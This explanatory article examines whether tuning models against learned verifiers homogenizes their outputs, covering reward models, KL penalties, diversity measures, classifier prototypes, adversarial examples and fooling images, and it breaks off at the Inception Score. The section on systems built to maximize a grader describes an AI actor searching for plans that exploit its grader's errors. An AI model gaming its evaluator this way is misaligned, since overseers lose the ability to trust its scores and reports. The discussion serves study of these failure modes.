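# Optimization toward a verifier's prototypes and the homogenization of model outputs

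## What learned verifiers, prototypes and homogenization are

Homogenization, in the study of AI models, is a fall in the variety of what the models produce. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that, when asked five separate times for a joke about coffee, can return the same pun about a police report each time. The pun is an acceptable answer, but so are many others. The *base model*, which is the language model after pretraining on a large body of text and before any tuning for use, tends to produce a wider range of acceptable answers than the tuned chatbot does.

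Some part of tuning narrows the range of a model's outputs. Much of tuning consists of raising a score, which often comes from a second model that has learned from examples what a good output looks like. This second model may score outputs highest when they resemble the typical examples it learned from. If so, tuning against it would push a chatbot or an image generator towards canonical, simplified outputs that are all alike. Researchers disagree about how much of the observed sameness arises this way.

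### Exact checkers and learned verifiers

The arrangement has two parts: a generator, which produces candidate outputs, and a verifier, which assigns each candidate a score.

The simplest verifier is an *exact checker*, a program that tests an output against a fixed rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on tuning language models, gives two examples. In the first, a model works out the sum of all primes below 20 and marks its final answer. The checker extracts that answer and awards 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs it on inputs whose results are known. An exact checker gives all correct outputs the same score, so a recursive function and a loop both earn 1 if they pass the tests.

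Nobody can write such a rule for whether a joke is funny or an explanation is clear, so developers use a *learned verifier*, a model trained to do the scoring. The oldest type is the classifier, which takes an input and returns a probability for each of a set of categories, such as "cat" and "dog" for a photograph. One version that language-model developers use, the outcome reward model, is trained on solutions labeled right or wrong and estimates the probability that a new solution ends in the correct answer. Developers can therefore score solutions to a mathematics problem with either an exact checker or a learned verifier, and the two may reward different things.

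A *reward model* learns from comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns to give each answer a single number from which one could have predicted their choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. If answers *i* and *j* have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a rater prefers *i* is

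$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, Lambert explains, developers add a small layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of the text into one number. The comparisons record which answer raters preferred but not why, so if raters lean slightly towards familiar phrasing, the reward model will give it higher scores, whether or not anyone intended this.

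An *AI judge* is an existing language model that developers prompt to grade answers, without training it for the task. The prompt contains grading instructions, a question and one or more answers. One widely used judging prompt includes instructions to disregard the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests that its designers expected these to bias the verdict. On tests built for reward models, AI judges have tended to do worse than models trained specifically to output a score, according to Lambert.

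### Ways of optimizing against a score

The most direct method uses no generator. An image classifier for 224-by-224-pixel pictures in three colours takes about 150,000 numbers as input, and calculus gives the direction in which to change each number to raise the score for "cat". A gradient search moves all the numbers a small step in those directions, recomputes the directions and repeats, while the classifier stays fixed. Researchers call this search *activation maximization* when the aim is to find the input that maximizes a chosen neuron's activation or a class score. The method is harder to apply to text, because words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts.

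Best-of-*n* sampling is a cruder method in which the generator produces *n* answers to a prompt, the verifier scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user receives only the first. The generator does not change, so the method can only select answers that the generator could already produce. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers then train the generator on the highest-scoring answers, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

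Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The model writes answers, the verifier scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left alone, this process can wander far from sensible language in pursuit of points, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the tuned model's output probabilities depart from those of the *reference model* from which tuning started. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*, the tuned model π should maximize

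$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where *r* is the verifier's score and β sets the price of departure. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over answers that the tuned model gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. Suppose that tuning discards answers which together made up half of the reference model's probability and doubles the probability of everything else. The KL term is then ln 2, about 0.69. Keeping only one hundredth of the original probability costs ln 100, about 4.6. The penalty charges for lost variety, then, but a modest gain in score can pay the bill if β is small. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it altogether for training with exact checkers, where, Lambert notes, the reward is less prone to over-optimization.

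### The stages of training

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining and *supervised fine-tuning*. After pretraining alone, a base model prompted with "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling out a quiz sheet. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to answer the question. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses word by word, using the same loss function as in pretraining. No verifier scores the model's own outputs at this stage. But the responses now come largely from other language models, so the fine-tuned model can inherit any narrowness in those models' outputs.

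Preference tuning follows, by reinforcement learning against a reward model or by *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO uses the same kind of comparison data but trains no separate reward model. For each pair it widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, measured by how much the probability of each has changed relative to the reference model. The quantity

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

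takes the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, which is why Lambert insists that DPO still learns a reward model, only an implicit one. A side effect is that the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected one further. In its standard form the method works through a fixed set of pairs, so that raters' preferences reach the model without any verifier ever scoring what it currently writes.

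Many developers then add a round of reinforcement learning with exact checkers, mainly on mathematics and code. The order varies by model, and some experimental models go straight from pretraining to this stage. Those models matter for studying homogenization because their training skips both imitation and human preferences.

### Prototypes

The idea that a category has a centre comes from psychology. Rosch and Mervis (1975) describe some natural categories as built around a prototype, meaning the "clearest cases, best examples of the category", with other members further out. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Typical members tend to share many features with the rest of their category and few with neighbouring ones. On an older view, a category is a list of required features, and anything that has them all belongs equally.

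Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word "prototype" and use it in several senses. Some use it for the centre of a class, calculated by averaging the *embeddings* of its members. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, arranged so that similar items have similar lists. Others use it for an actual training item, or a fragment of one, that stands in for the class to explain a model's decision, such as the patch of a photograph that shows a beak. In work on activation maximization, it can mean the highest-scoring input that a search found. Such an input can lie far from every real photograph, whereas an average of robins lies among the robins.

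In the sense closest to Rosch's, a prototype is the central or most typical example of a category as the verifier has learned it. A search for high-scoring inputs might end at this prototype. It might also end at a *caricature*, which exaggerates the features separating its category from the others beyond what is found in real examples, or at an *adversarial example*, which receives a high-confidence score from the model although people see nothing in it to warrant that score.

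Reward models fit the idea less neatly than classifiers do, because they learn from preferred and rejected answers, and "good answer" is only loosely a category. They may still give their highest scores to answers that resemble the typical preferred answer. This is different from favoring text that is typical of language in general, which Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar, probable text over unusual text of equal quality. For example, a polished list with a friendly closing line may be typical of preferred answers but rather untypical of English prose.

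### Homogenization and how to measure it

Outputs can become similar at three levels. The first is within one model's answers to a single prompt, as in the coffee joke. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when these answers concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable ones. The second is across prompts, which is harder to spot from a single conversation. A model asked for a ghost story, a romance and a war story may give all three the same structure and the same wistful last paragraph. The third is across models from different companies, which can converge so that switching chatbots no longer provides a second opinion. Similarity at one level doesn't imply similarity at another. For example, a model that always answers a given prompt the same way may still give very different answers to different prompts.

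Most measurements start by drawing a batch of answers to each prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, draw sixteen at a fixed sampling temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word. One of their measures, embedding distance, is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers; 0 means that every answer has the same embedding. Another counts *distinct n-grams*. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the measure divides the number of different *n*-grams by the total. The sentence "the coffee got mugged" contains three two-word runs, so two copies of it contain six, of which three are different, for a score of 0.5. Since longer texts repeat themselves more, Karouzos and colleagues use a version that corrects for the number of different *n*-grams expected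 in a text of that length. The two kinds of measure can disagree, because a model can put one idea into many different words.

The Vendi score reports variety as a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. One chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common, and fills an *n*-by-*n* table *K* with the similarity of every pair of outputs. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of *K*/*n* are never negative and sum to one, so one can treat them like the shares of species in a forest, compute their entropy and take the exponential:

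$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The result runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

If four outputs form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, the table has a two-by-two block of ones for each pair and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the table by four gives eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, and the exponential of ln 2 is 2, so the four outputs count as two. If three outputs were identical and the fourth shared nothing with them, the eigenvalues would be ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score would be about 1.75, compared with 1 for the five coffee jokes.

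*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, places the Vendi score in a family that mostly yields an effective number of distinct elements. This makes the score easier to interpret than an average distance. In a large sample with two equally common and wholly different kinds of output, the average dissimilarity between two random draws is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75 and with eight 0.875, so each doubling adds less, whereas the Vendi score goes from 2 to 4 to 8. The score depends on the similarity function, and real text seldom yields similarities of zero, since even two unrelated coffee jokes share a topic. It also does not measure quality. Sixteen unrelated strings of gibberish would score high, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a separate measure of quality.

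### The hypothesis and its rivals

The suspicion about learned verifiers amounts to a chain of three claims:

1. Learned verifiers give their highest scores to typical outputs, those nearest the prototypes they have learned.
2. Optimization amplifies this preference, so that a slight lean in the scores becomes a strong lean in what the generator produces.
3. Outputs therefore converge, on one another and on the canonical case.

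Evidence that outputs converge does not show that they converge toward the verifier's prototypes. A generator could converge on a single, very atypical output because the verifier rewards some quirk. A verifier that scores typical outputs higher also doesn't guarantee convergence, since a strong KL penalty or a small *n* may preserve most of the original variety. Zhang and colleagues trace typicality bias to the human raters. If they are right, even a reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would reproduce the bias.

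Other possible explanations don't require such a bias. One is narrow training data. In a branch of Olmo 3, a family of language models with openly released weights and training data, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models, and a model that imitates two teachers may well come to sound like them. Another is the training objective. Some researchers argue that maximizing reward under a KL penalty amplifies majority answers even when the reward isn't biased towards typical ones. Finally, tuning may reduce variety simply by removing bad answers. A base model asked three times for the sum of the primes below 20 might say 77, 75 and 67, while a tuned model says 77 each time, which reduces variety without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from the loss of good alternatives by measuring diversity twice on tasks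 with checkable answers, once over all sixteen outputs and once over only the correct ones.

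## Which input a classifier scores highest

The suspicion about learned verifiers starts from the claim that they score typical examples highest. This claim is easiest to check for classifiers, because we can state exactly what their scores mean.

### The dispute over faces

Researchers argued over a version of this claim in 2022, using human faces as the example. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. One step of that argument is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had suggested that an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might aim for a future that keeps repeating one perfect moment. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet trained systems don't leave out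 noses. Almost none of the computer-generated portraits on the website This Person Does Not Exist have odd anatomy, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes small errors instead, and Grace saw little reason to expect those to be disastrous.

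Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares accepted that an AI can learn what a face is, but argued that asking it for the most face-like thing possible produces something no person would take for a face.

A defender of Grace thought the request was confused and argued that the natural way to get the most face-like image is to take a face generator's most probable output. StyleGAN, the type of generator behind the website, turns a list of random numbers, called latents, into a picture. Each number follows a bell curve that peaks at zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The defender posted the picture that one version of StyleGAN produces from that list, and it shows a normal face.

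This test has a technical weakness, which is that the most probable list of latents need not yield the most probable picture, because the generator may squeeze some regions of latent space and stretch others. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) give the same warning about generators of this kind in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. But Soares's supporters had a more basic complaint, that the defender had maximized the wrong thing. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest on some measure of quality, not the most probable one, which might be a single word, or one word repeated to the end of the page. The counterpart for faces would be to take a model that judges whether a picture is a face, hold it fixed, and search for the picture with the highest score.

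Both sides expected that search to produce something grotesque. Soares's supporters took this as proof of their point. They argued that nobody makes faces by maximizing a discriminator (the part of StyleGAN's training system that tells real photographs from generated ones) because everyone knows that it fails. Grace's defenders argued instead that engineers know how to get good faces by sampling from a generator, and that future systems could work the same way.

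Two further objections to Grace don't depend on which image counts as the most face-like. The first is that a generator trained on portraits can only match those portraits, whereas people will want AI systems to do some things better than any example. The second is that people can recognize a bad face at a glance, and one bad portrait in a million does no harm, but they can't judge a complicated plan of action that easily, and one bad plan in a million could do harm.

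### Two different probabilities

The two sides were speaking of different quantities. A classifier learns $p(\text{class}\mid x)$, the probability that a given input *x* belongs to a class. A generator draws from $p(x\mid\text{class})$, the distribution of inputs within the class. For a picture *x*, the probability $p(\text{face}\mid x)$ is high if hardly anything except a face looks like *x*, while $p(x\mid\text{face})$ is high if many faces look like *x*. Bayes' rule connects them:

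$$p(x\mid\text{class}) = \frac{p(\text{class}\mid x)\;p(x)}{p(\text{class})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every input, so the difference comes entirely from $p(x)$, which measures how common inputs like *x* are. For example, a picture can be unmistakably a face and still resemble almost no face anyone has photographed.

A small example makes the gap visible. Suppose that two equally common species of bird differ only in the length of their beaks. In suitable units, beak length *x* follows a bell curve with variance 1 in both species, with a mean of −1 in the short-beaked species and +1 in the long-beaked one. The ideal classifier compares the two densities, and the logarithm of the odds that a bird is long-beaked is

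$$\ln\frac{p(\text{long}\mid x)}{p(\text{short}\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x.$$

The squares cancel and leave a straight line. Converting the odds to probabilities gives these values:

| Beak length *x* | Classifier's confidence in "long-beaked" | Density of long-beaked birds, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 13.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 61% |
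| 3 | 0.998 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.03% |

Birds with beak lengths of 0 and 2 are equally typical of the long-beaked species, but the classifier gives them scores of 0.50 and 0.98. The most typical bird, at 1, scores 0.88, which is lower than half of its species. These scores are not errors, because the classifier was only meant to tell the species apart. A bird with a beak of length 3 is rare, but it almost certainly belongs to the long-beaked species.

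### Caricatures and meaningless patterns

A search for the highest score in this example would keep lengthening the beak until the search stopped, producing a caricature. The same can happen with any classifier whose score is a linear function of its features, because a linear function has no peak. Selecting among real birds also favors exaggerated beaks, but to a lesser degree. If one draws 16 long-beaked birds at random and keeps the top scorer, its beak will measure about 2.8 on average. A reward model's final layer is typically linear too, so nothing in its form makes the score peak at the typical good answer.

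Which features a caricature exaggerates depends on the alternatives. If the other species had a mean of +3 instead of −1, the species at +1 and its prototype would be unchanged, but the log-odds would be 4 − 2*x*, and the shortest beaks would score highest.

The spread of the alternatives also matters. Suppose the other birds still average −1 but have a variance of 4. The log-odds now have a peak, at about 1.67. With a variance of 100, the peak falls at 1.02, very close to the average long-beaked bird. A classifier that learns to separate a compact class from a wide range of alternatives can therefore give its highest score to an input close to the prototype. If the classifier instead learns to separate close neighbors, it scores exaggerated examples above typical ones. Reward models seem closer to this second case, since raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, often from the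 same model.

Real inputs also have many dimensions, so an input can score high for reasons other than exaggerated features of its class. Suppose each bird has 10,000 further measurements unrelated to its species, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A perfect classifier would ignore them, but one that has learned from a limited number of birds will give each a small positive or negative weight, say 0.001 in size. On a real bird, these contributions nearly cancel and typically shift the log-odds by about 0.1. But a search can push every measurement by one unit in whichever direction raises the score, which adds 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 to the log-odds.

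If the search starts from the average short-beaked bird, it raises the log-odds of "long-beaked" from −2 to 8 and the confidence from 0.12 to 0.9997. The beak is as short as before and no single measurement is unusual, so the bird is an adversarial example. A photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers, which gives the search more ways to do this than the bird's measurements do.

Whether a prototype, a caricature or a meaningless pattern wins depends on the form of the score and on what else restrains the search.

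### How a density model brings back the prototype

A score based on distance does peak at the prototype. If the score for "long-beaked" is $-(x-1)^2/2$, a beak of length 1 scores highest. But if one computes such a score for each species and converts the two into a probability in the usual way, their difference is again 2*x*, and a caricature scores higher than the prototype. The prototype scores highest only if the score measures closeness to one class alone, not closeness relative to the others.

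Montavon and colleagues describe a more general remedy, which they call an expert. It is a second model that estimates $p(x)$, the density of the data, and the search maximizes

$$\log p(\text{class}\mid x) + \log p(x).$$

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals $\log p(x\mid\text{class})$ plus a constant, so the input that maximizes it is the most probable member of the class. For the long-beaked birds, that is *x* = 1. The expert also rules out the meaningless pattern, because moving 10,000 irrelevant measurements by one unit each lowers $\log p(x)$ by 5,000 and raises $\log p(\text{class}\mid x)$ by at most about 2.

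Good density models are hard to build, so a common substitute is a penalty λ‖*x*‖² on inputs far from zero. Montavon and colleagues report that with photographs this yields mostly gray images with a few edges and patches of color in strategic places. For the birds, the highest-scoring input is at 2.2 when λ is 0.005, at 1.3 when λ is 0.05 and at 0.74 when λ is 0.25. It coincides with the average long-beaked bird only when λ is about 0.12, and the penalty itself gives no basis for choosing that value.

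The search result therefore depends on how well the expert fits the data. If the expert is coarse or missing, the search maximizes the classifier's confidence alone. If the expert overfits, the search returns inputs to which the expert assigns high probability, more or less regardless of the classifier. Montavon and colleagues recommend a slightly weak expert for finding a classifier's flaws, such as one that merely favors natural colors, because a strong one could hide them. For someone who wants to know what a correctly learned class looks like, they say an expert that is too weak is the bigger concern.

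Montavon and colleagues searched for the images that a small network for reading handwritten digits scored highest, constraining the search with a simple penalty, an expert and a generator in turn. The network classified every resulting image with full certainty, but only the expert and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits, so the network's confidence could not be used to identify which images resembled real digits. Montavon and colleagues call all of these images prototypes, meaning only that a search found them.

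In language model tuning, the reference model serves as the expert, and the KL penalty sets its weight. This makes it harder to attribute typical outputs to the verifier. A tuned model may write conventional prose because the verifier rewarded it, or because the reference model already produced it and the verifier contributed little.

Finding the most probable member of a class also differs from drawing members at random. About two thirds of the long-beaked birds have beaks between 0 and 2, and a generator that samples from the species will reproduce that spread, but a search for the maximum returns *x* = 1 every time. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that no single image can represent a class that has several clusters or a very elongated shape. Maximizing even a perfect measure of typicality would produce only one face, whereas Grace's website shows a different face on every visit because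 it samples.

### Neural collapse

The measurements in the bird example were fixed, but a deep network learns its own. Its earlier layers turn an image into a list of features *h*, and its last layer computes a score $w_c\cdot h + b_c$ for each class *c*, where $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ is a constant. One well-known finding seems at first to show that a network arranges its features so that the prototype scores highest.

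Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image datasets. They continued well past the point at which the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this late phase the features settled into a very regular pattern, which they named neural collapse:

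- The features of all training images in a class gather at a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from their common center, the class means become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. Two classes point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and with *C* classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(*C* − 1).
- Each class's weights $w_c$ line up with its mean.
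- The network assigns an image to the class whose mean is nearest.

A class that has shrunk to one point, with membership decided by distance from it, sounds like Rosch's prototype in its purest form. But the score does not peak there. Write $\mu_c$ for the class mean measured from the common center, let the weights be $\alpha\mu_c$, and consider an input whose features lie at $t\mu_c$, so that *t* = 1 is the class mean itself. If the constants $b_c$ are equal, the lead of class *c* over every other class is

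$$\alpha\,t\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2\,\frac{C}{C-1},$$

which grows in proportion to *t*. With ten classes and a lead of 5 at the class mean, the network's confidence there is 0.943. Twice as far out the lead is 10 and the confidence is 0.9996. The nearest mean is still that of class *c*, so the fourth regularity holds all along the line. It settles which class wins and leaves the size of the victory open. Neural collapse does single out a direction, because among features of a given length the score is highest for those that point along the class mean. It sets no distance at which to stop.

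The pattern also describes the features of training images, not images a search might construct. Many different inputs can produce the same features, and an input whose features land on the "cat" mean needn't look like a cat. However, Papyan and colleagues found that the networks became more robust to adversarial changes as the collapse progressed. This is some evidence that the regular geometry makes meaningless patterns harder to reach, though far from impossible.

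It is unclear how much of this carries over to the verifiers used in tuning. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes neural collapse as provably optimal for standard supervised objectives, so it is not specific to a few image datasets. But *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for the full pattern, which include having at most one more class than feature dimensions and training past zero error. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens usually has too many classes to meet the first condition. A reward model has one output and is trained on comparisons, so it has no set of class means that could form the pattern.

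### Do the scores follow human typicality?

Psychologists measure typicality by asking people how good an example of its category something is. *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the responses of networks trained only on photographs and their category labels would match such ratings. According to *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), the networks' responses reliably predicted people's ratings across eight object categories.

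This is the most direct support for the idea that classifiers favor typical examples, and it is stronger than the bird example would suggest. Among long-beaked birds, score and typicality are unrelated, because for every bird with a shorter beak than average there is an equally unusual one with a longer beak, which scores higher. If scores track typicality in photographs, it is probably because unusual objects, such as odd teapots, more often lack some of their category's distinguishing features than have too much of them. Rosch and Mervis's account also suggests that typical members should score higher, since they share little with neighboring categories and are therefore the easiest for a classifier to tell apart.

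The agreement that Lake and colleagues found covers only real photographs. Scores rise from odd examples to good ones, but the study leaves open whether they keep rising beyond the best real example. The range they studied may be the one that matters to a developer who picks the best of a few ordinary outputs, and within it a classifier would favor typical cases. A gradient search, however, can leave that range within a few steps.

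A classifier may also give an unusual input a low score only because it handles unusual inputs badly. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) reports that convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, generalize poorly to atypical images. Such a classifier would reject good but unfamiliar outputs even if it had learned no preference for the prototype, and a generator tuned to raise its scores would still lose variety.

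### Systems built to maximize a grader

In late 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied similar reasoning to AI systems that make plans. Some proposals for safe AI pair an actor, which suggests plans, with a grader, which scores them. For example, if the aim is to make diamonds, the grader might estimate how many diamonds each plan will yield. Turner argued that an actor built to maximize the grader's output searches for the plan with the highest estimate, not the plan that yields the most diamonds. If the grader misjudges any plans, the highest estimates are likely to be among its errors.

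Turner imagines a child whose only goal is to do what his mother would rate as good behavior. At first he works hard at school, because that gets an 8 or a 9. As he understands her better, he may discover that a strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard, together with a tilt of the head, would make her rate him 10 million. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for this. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner also thought that using several graders would not help, because the actor would still be trying to fool each of them.

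Turner's argument is narrower than it may seem. He was not objecting to using rewards in training, which shape a system without necessarily making it pursue high scores. Choosing the most enjoyable of five plans for an afternoon also doesn't count as maximizing a grader, because the person isn't searching all possible plans for the one they would rate most fun.

One critic replied that the argument is too broad, because a grader could award 1 to a single exactly specified plan and 0 to everything else, leaving an actor no errors to find. Turner agreed, but said this protection is lost once the grader has to recognize good plans that its designers could not have written down. This distinction is similar to the one between exact checkers and learned verifiers, although exact checkers can also have gaps.

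Other critics thought Turner was giving up too much. They argued that planning means searching for options that score well, and that if it is useful for intelligence, somebody will build systems that do it. Researchers would then do better to make the search safe than to renounce it. These critics added that a narrower search can still be dangerous, since people consider only a few plans at a time and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. Turner partly conceded this last point, but maintained that a sensible agent tries to avoid thoughts that would exploit its own judgment, whereas an agent that maximizes a grader searches for them.

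One commenter objected that the brain may plan by combining a sense of which plans are plausible with a judgment of whether they would work, much as some image generators combine a model of pictures with a classifier's score. Without the sense of plausibility, the highest-scoring plan would be nonsense. This approach has a drawback that had already come up in the dispute over faces, where one of Soares's supporters argued that keeping a search close to familiar examples gives up quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, because a good face is usually fairly typical, but more is lost when the best answer is unlike anything people have produced before.

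## What turns up when inputs are optimized against a classifier

Both sides in the dispute over faces expected a search for the most face-like image to produce something grotesque. Researchers have since run many such searches against photo classifiers. The results range from images that look like static to fairly realistic pictures, depending on how the search is constrained.

### Gradient ascent on an image

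Suppose one wants the image that a classifier scores highest as a lion. The search starts from random noise, plain gray or a photograph, and the classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class. Backpropagation, which normally calculates how to change a network's weights, then calculates how much the lion logit would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Each pixel takes a small step in the direction that raises the logit,

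$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_{\text{lion}}(x)}{\partial x},$$

and the cycle repeats with the new image. The step size η has to be small because the calculation holds only near the current image. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, run the cycle 1,000 times per image. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one, so different starting images can lead to different results.

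Zhu and Cangelosi maximize the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. Suppose a classifier knows only lions, tigers and leopards, and an image has a logit of 2 for lion and 0 for each of the others. The classifier gives lion a probability of 0.79. Raising the lion logit to 4 increases the probability to 0.965, but so does lowering the other two logits to −2. A search on the probability can therefore succeed by removing signs of tigers and leopards, without adding anything lion-like.

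The search can also work without gradients. An evolutionary search changes images at random, keeps those that score higher, and repeats. It uses only the scores, so it works even on a classifier whose internals are hidden.

### Small changes to photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make the network put each one in a wrong class they had chosen. They succeeded with every image they tried, on three kinds of network. In one demonstration, they altered a set of photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified them all as ostriches. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the average change was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. They named the altered images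 adversarial examples.

Random changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues say that adversarial examples lie in pockets that random sampling around an image rarely finds. This suggests that best-of-*n* sampling with a small *n* would seldom find one, whereas a gradient search moves directly toward them.

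*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the pockets to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. In this explanation, many tiny changes to the input, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in the score, as in the example of the bird with 10,000 irrelevant measurements.

Different networks share some of these weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to defeat one small network, then gave them to another with a different number of units, which made errors on 7% to 20% of them. Somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The second network's errors suggest that the alterations exploited more than the accidents of the first network's training.

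One possible reason is that some of the patterns help predict the class. Networks can use fine textures and other high-frequency details that people don't notice, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out, and researchers often call such details non-robust features. Some of the patterns may also be recognizable to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the adversarial changes to the same image across different networks and found shapes that people could recognize, including a frog. An adversarial change may therefore contain a faint sketch of the target class beneath noise specific to one network, though the study does not rule out other causes.

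### Searches without a photograph to start from

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement to stay close to a real image and evolved images from scratch in two ways. One method changed each pixel independently, which tends to produce static. The other used a small network to calculate each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

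Both methods soon produced images that look nothing like digits but that a classifier of handwritten digits labeled with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of pixel-by-pixel evolution, the median confidence across the classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for natural images.

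People given no hint would not recognize these patterned images, but once they know the class they can often see what the classifier responded to. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had been raising the score. The search produced something like a caricature, multiplying the features that distinguish a class and leaving out the rest of the object.

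The patterned method could produce recognizable images. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed images by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet often gave the results labels related to the labels people had given them. But in the search that Nguyen and colleagues ran, an image did not have to be recognizable to score well.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image and stopping when the classifier's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty that favored more natural images made the results easier to recognize but slightly lowered the confidence, so the most recognizable images were not the highest-scoring ones.

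Images optimized for the cat and dog classes scored lower than most. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that ImageNet has many breeds, and an image can score high as a Japanese spaniel only if it scores low as a Blenheim spaniel. The other is that the network was trained on more images of cats and dogs than of anything else, and was therefore harder to fool about them.

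Separate runs of these searches usually found different kinds of image for the same class, though for the digits 9, 6 and 2 some runs settled on similar designs. This suggests that optimizing against a classifier is not enough to make outputs alike. If thousands of unrelated images can all reach 99.99% confidence, the outcome depends on where the search starts and which changes it can make.

The study also offers some support for Turner's doubt about using several graders. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks with different designs, and that average still reached 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Retraining the digit classifier to recognize the fooling images left it as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before, but one round of retraining cut the ImageNet classifier's median confidence from 88% to 12%.

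### The Inception Score

Researchers have also used classifiers to grade whole image generators. The Inception Score does this with Inception, a network trained on ImageNet. It rewards a generator if the network is confident about the class of each image and if the images cover many classes:

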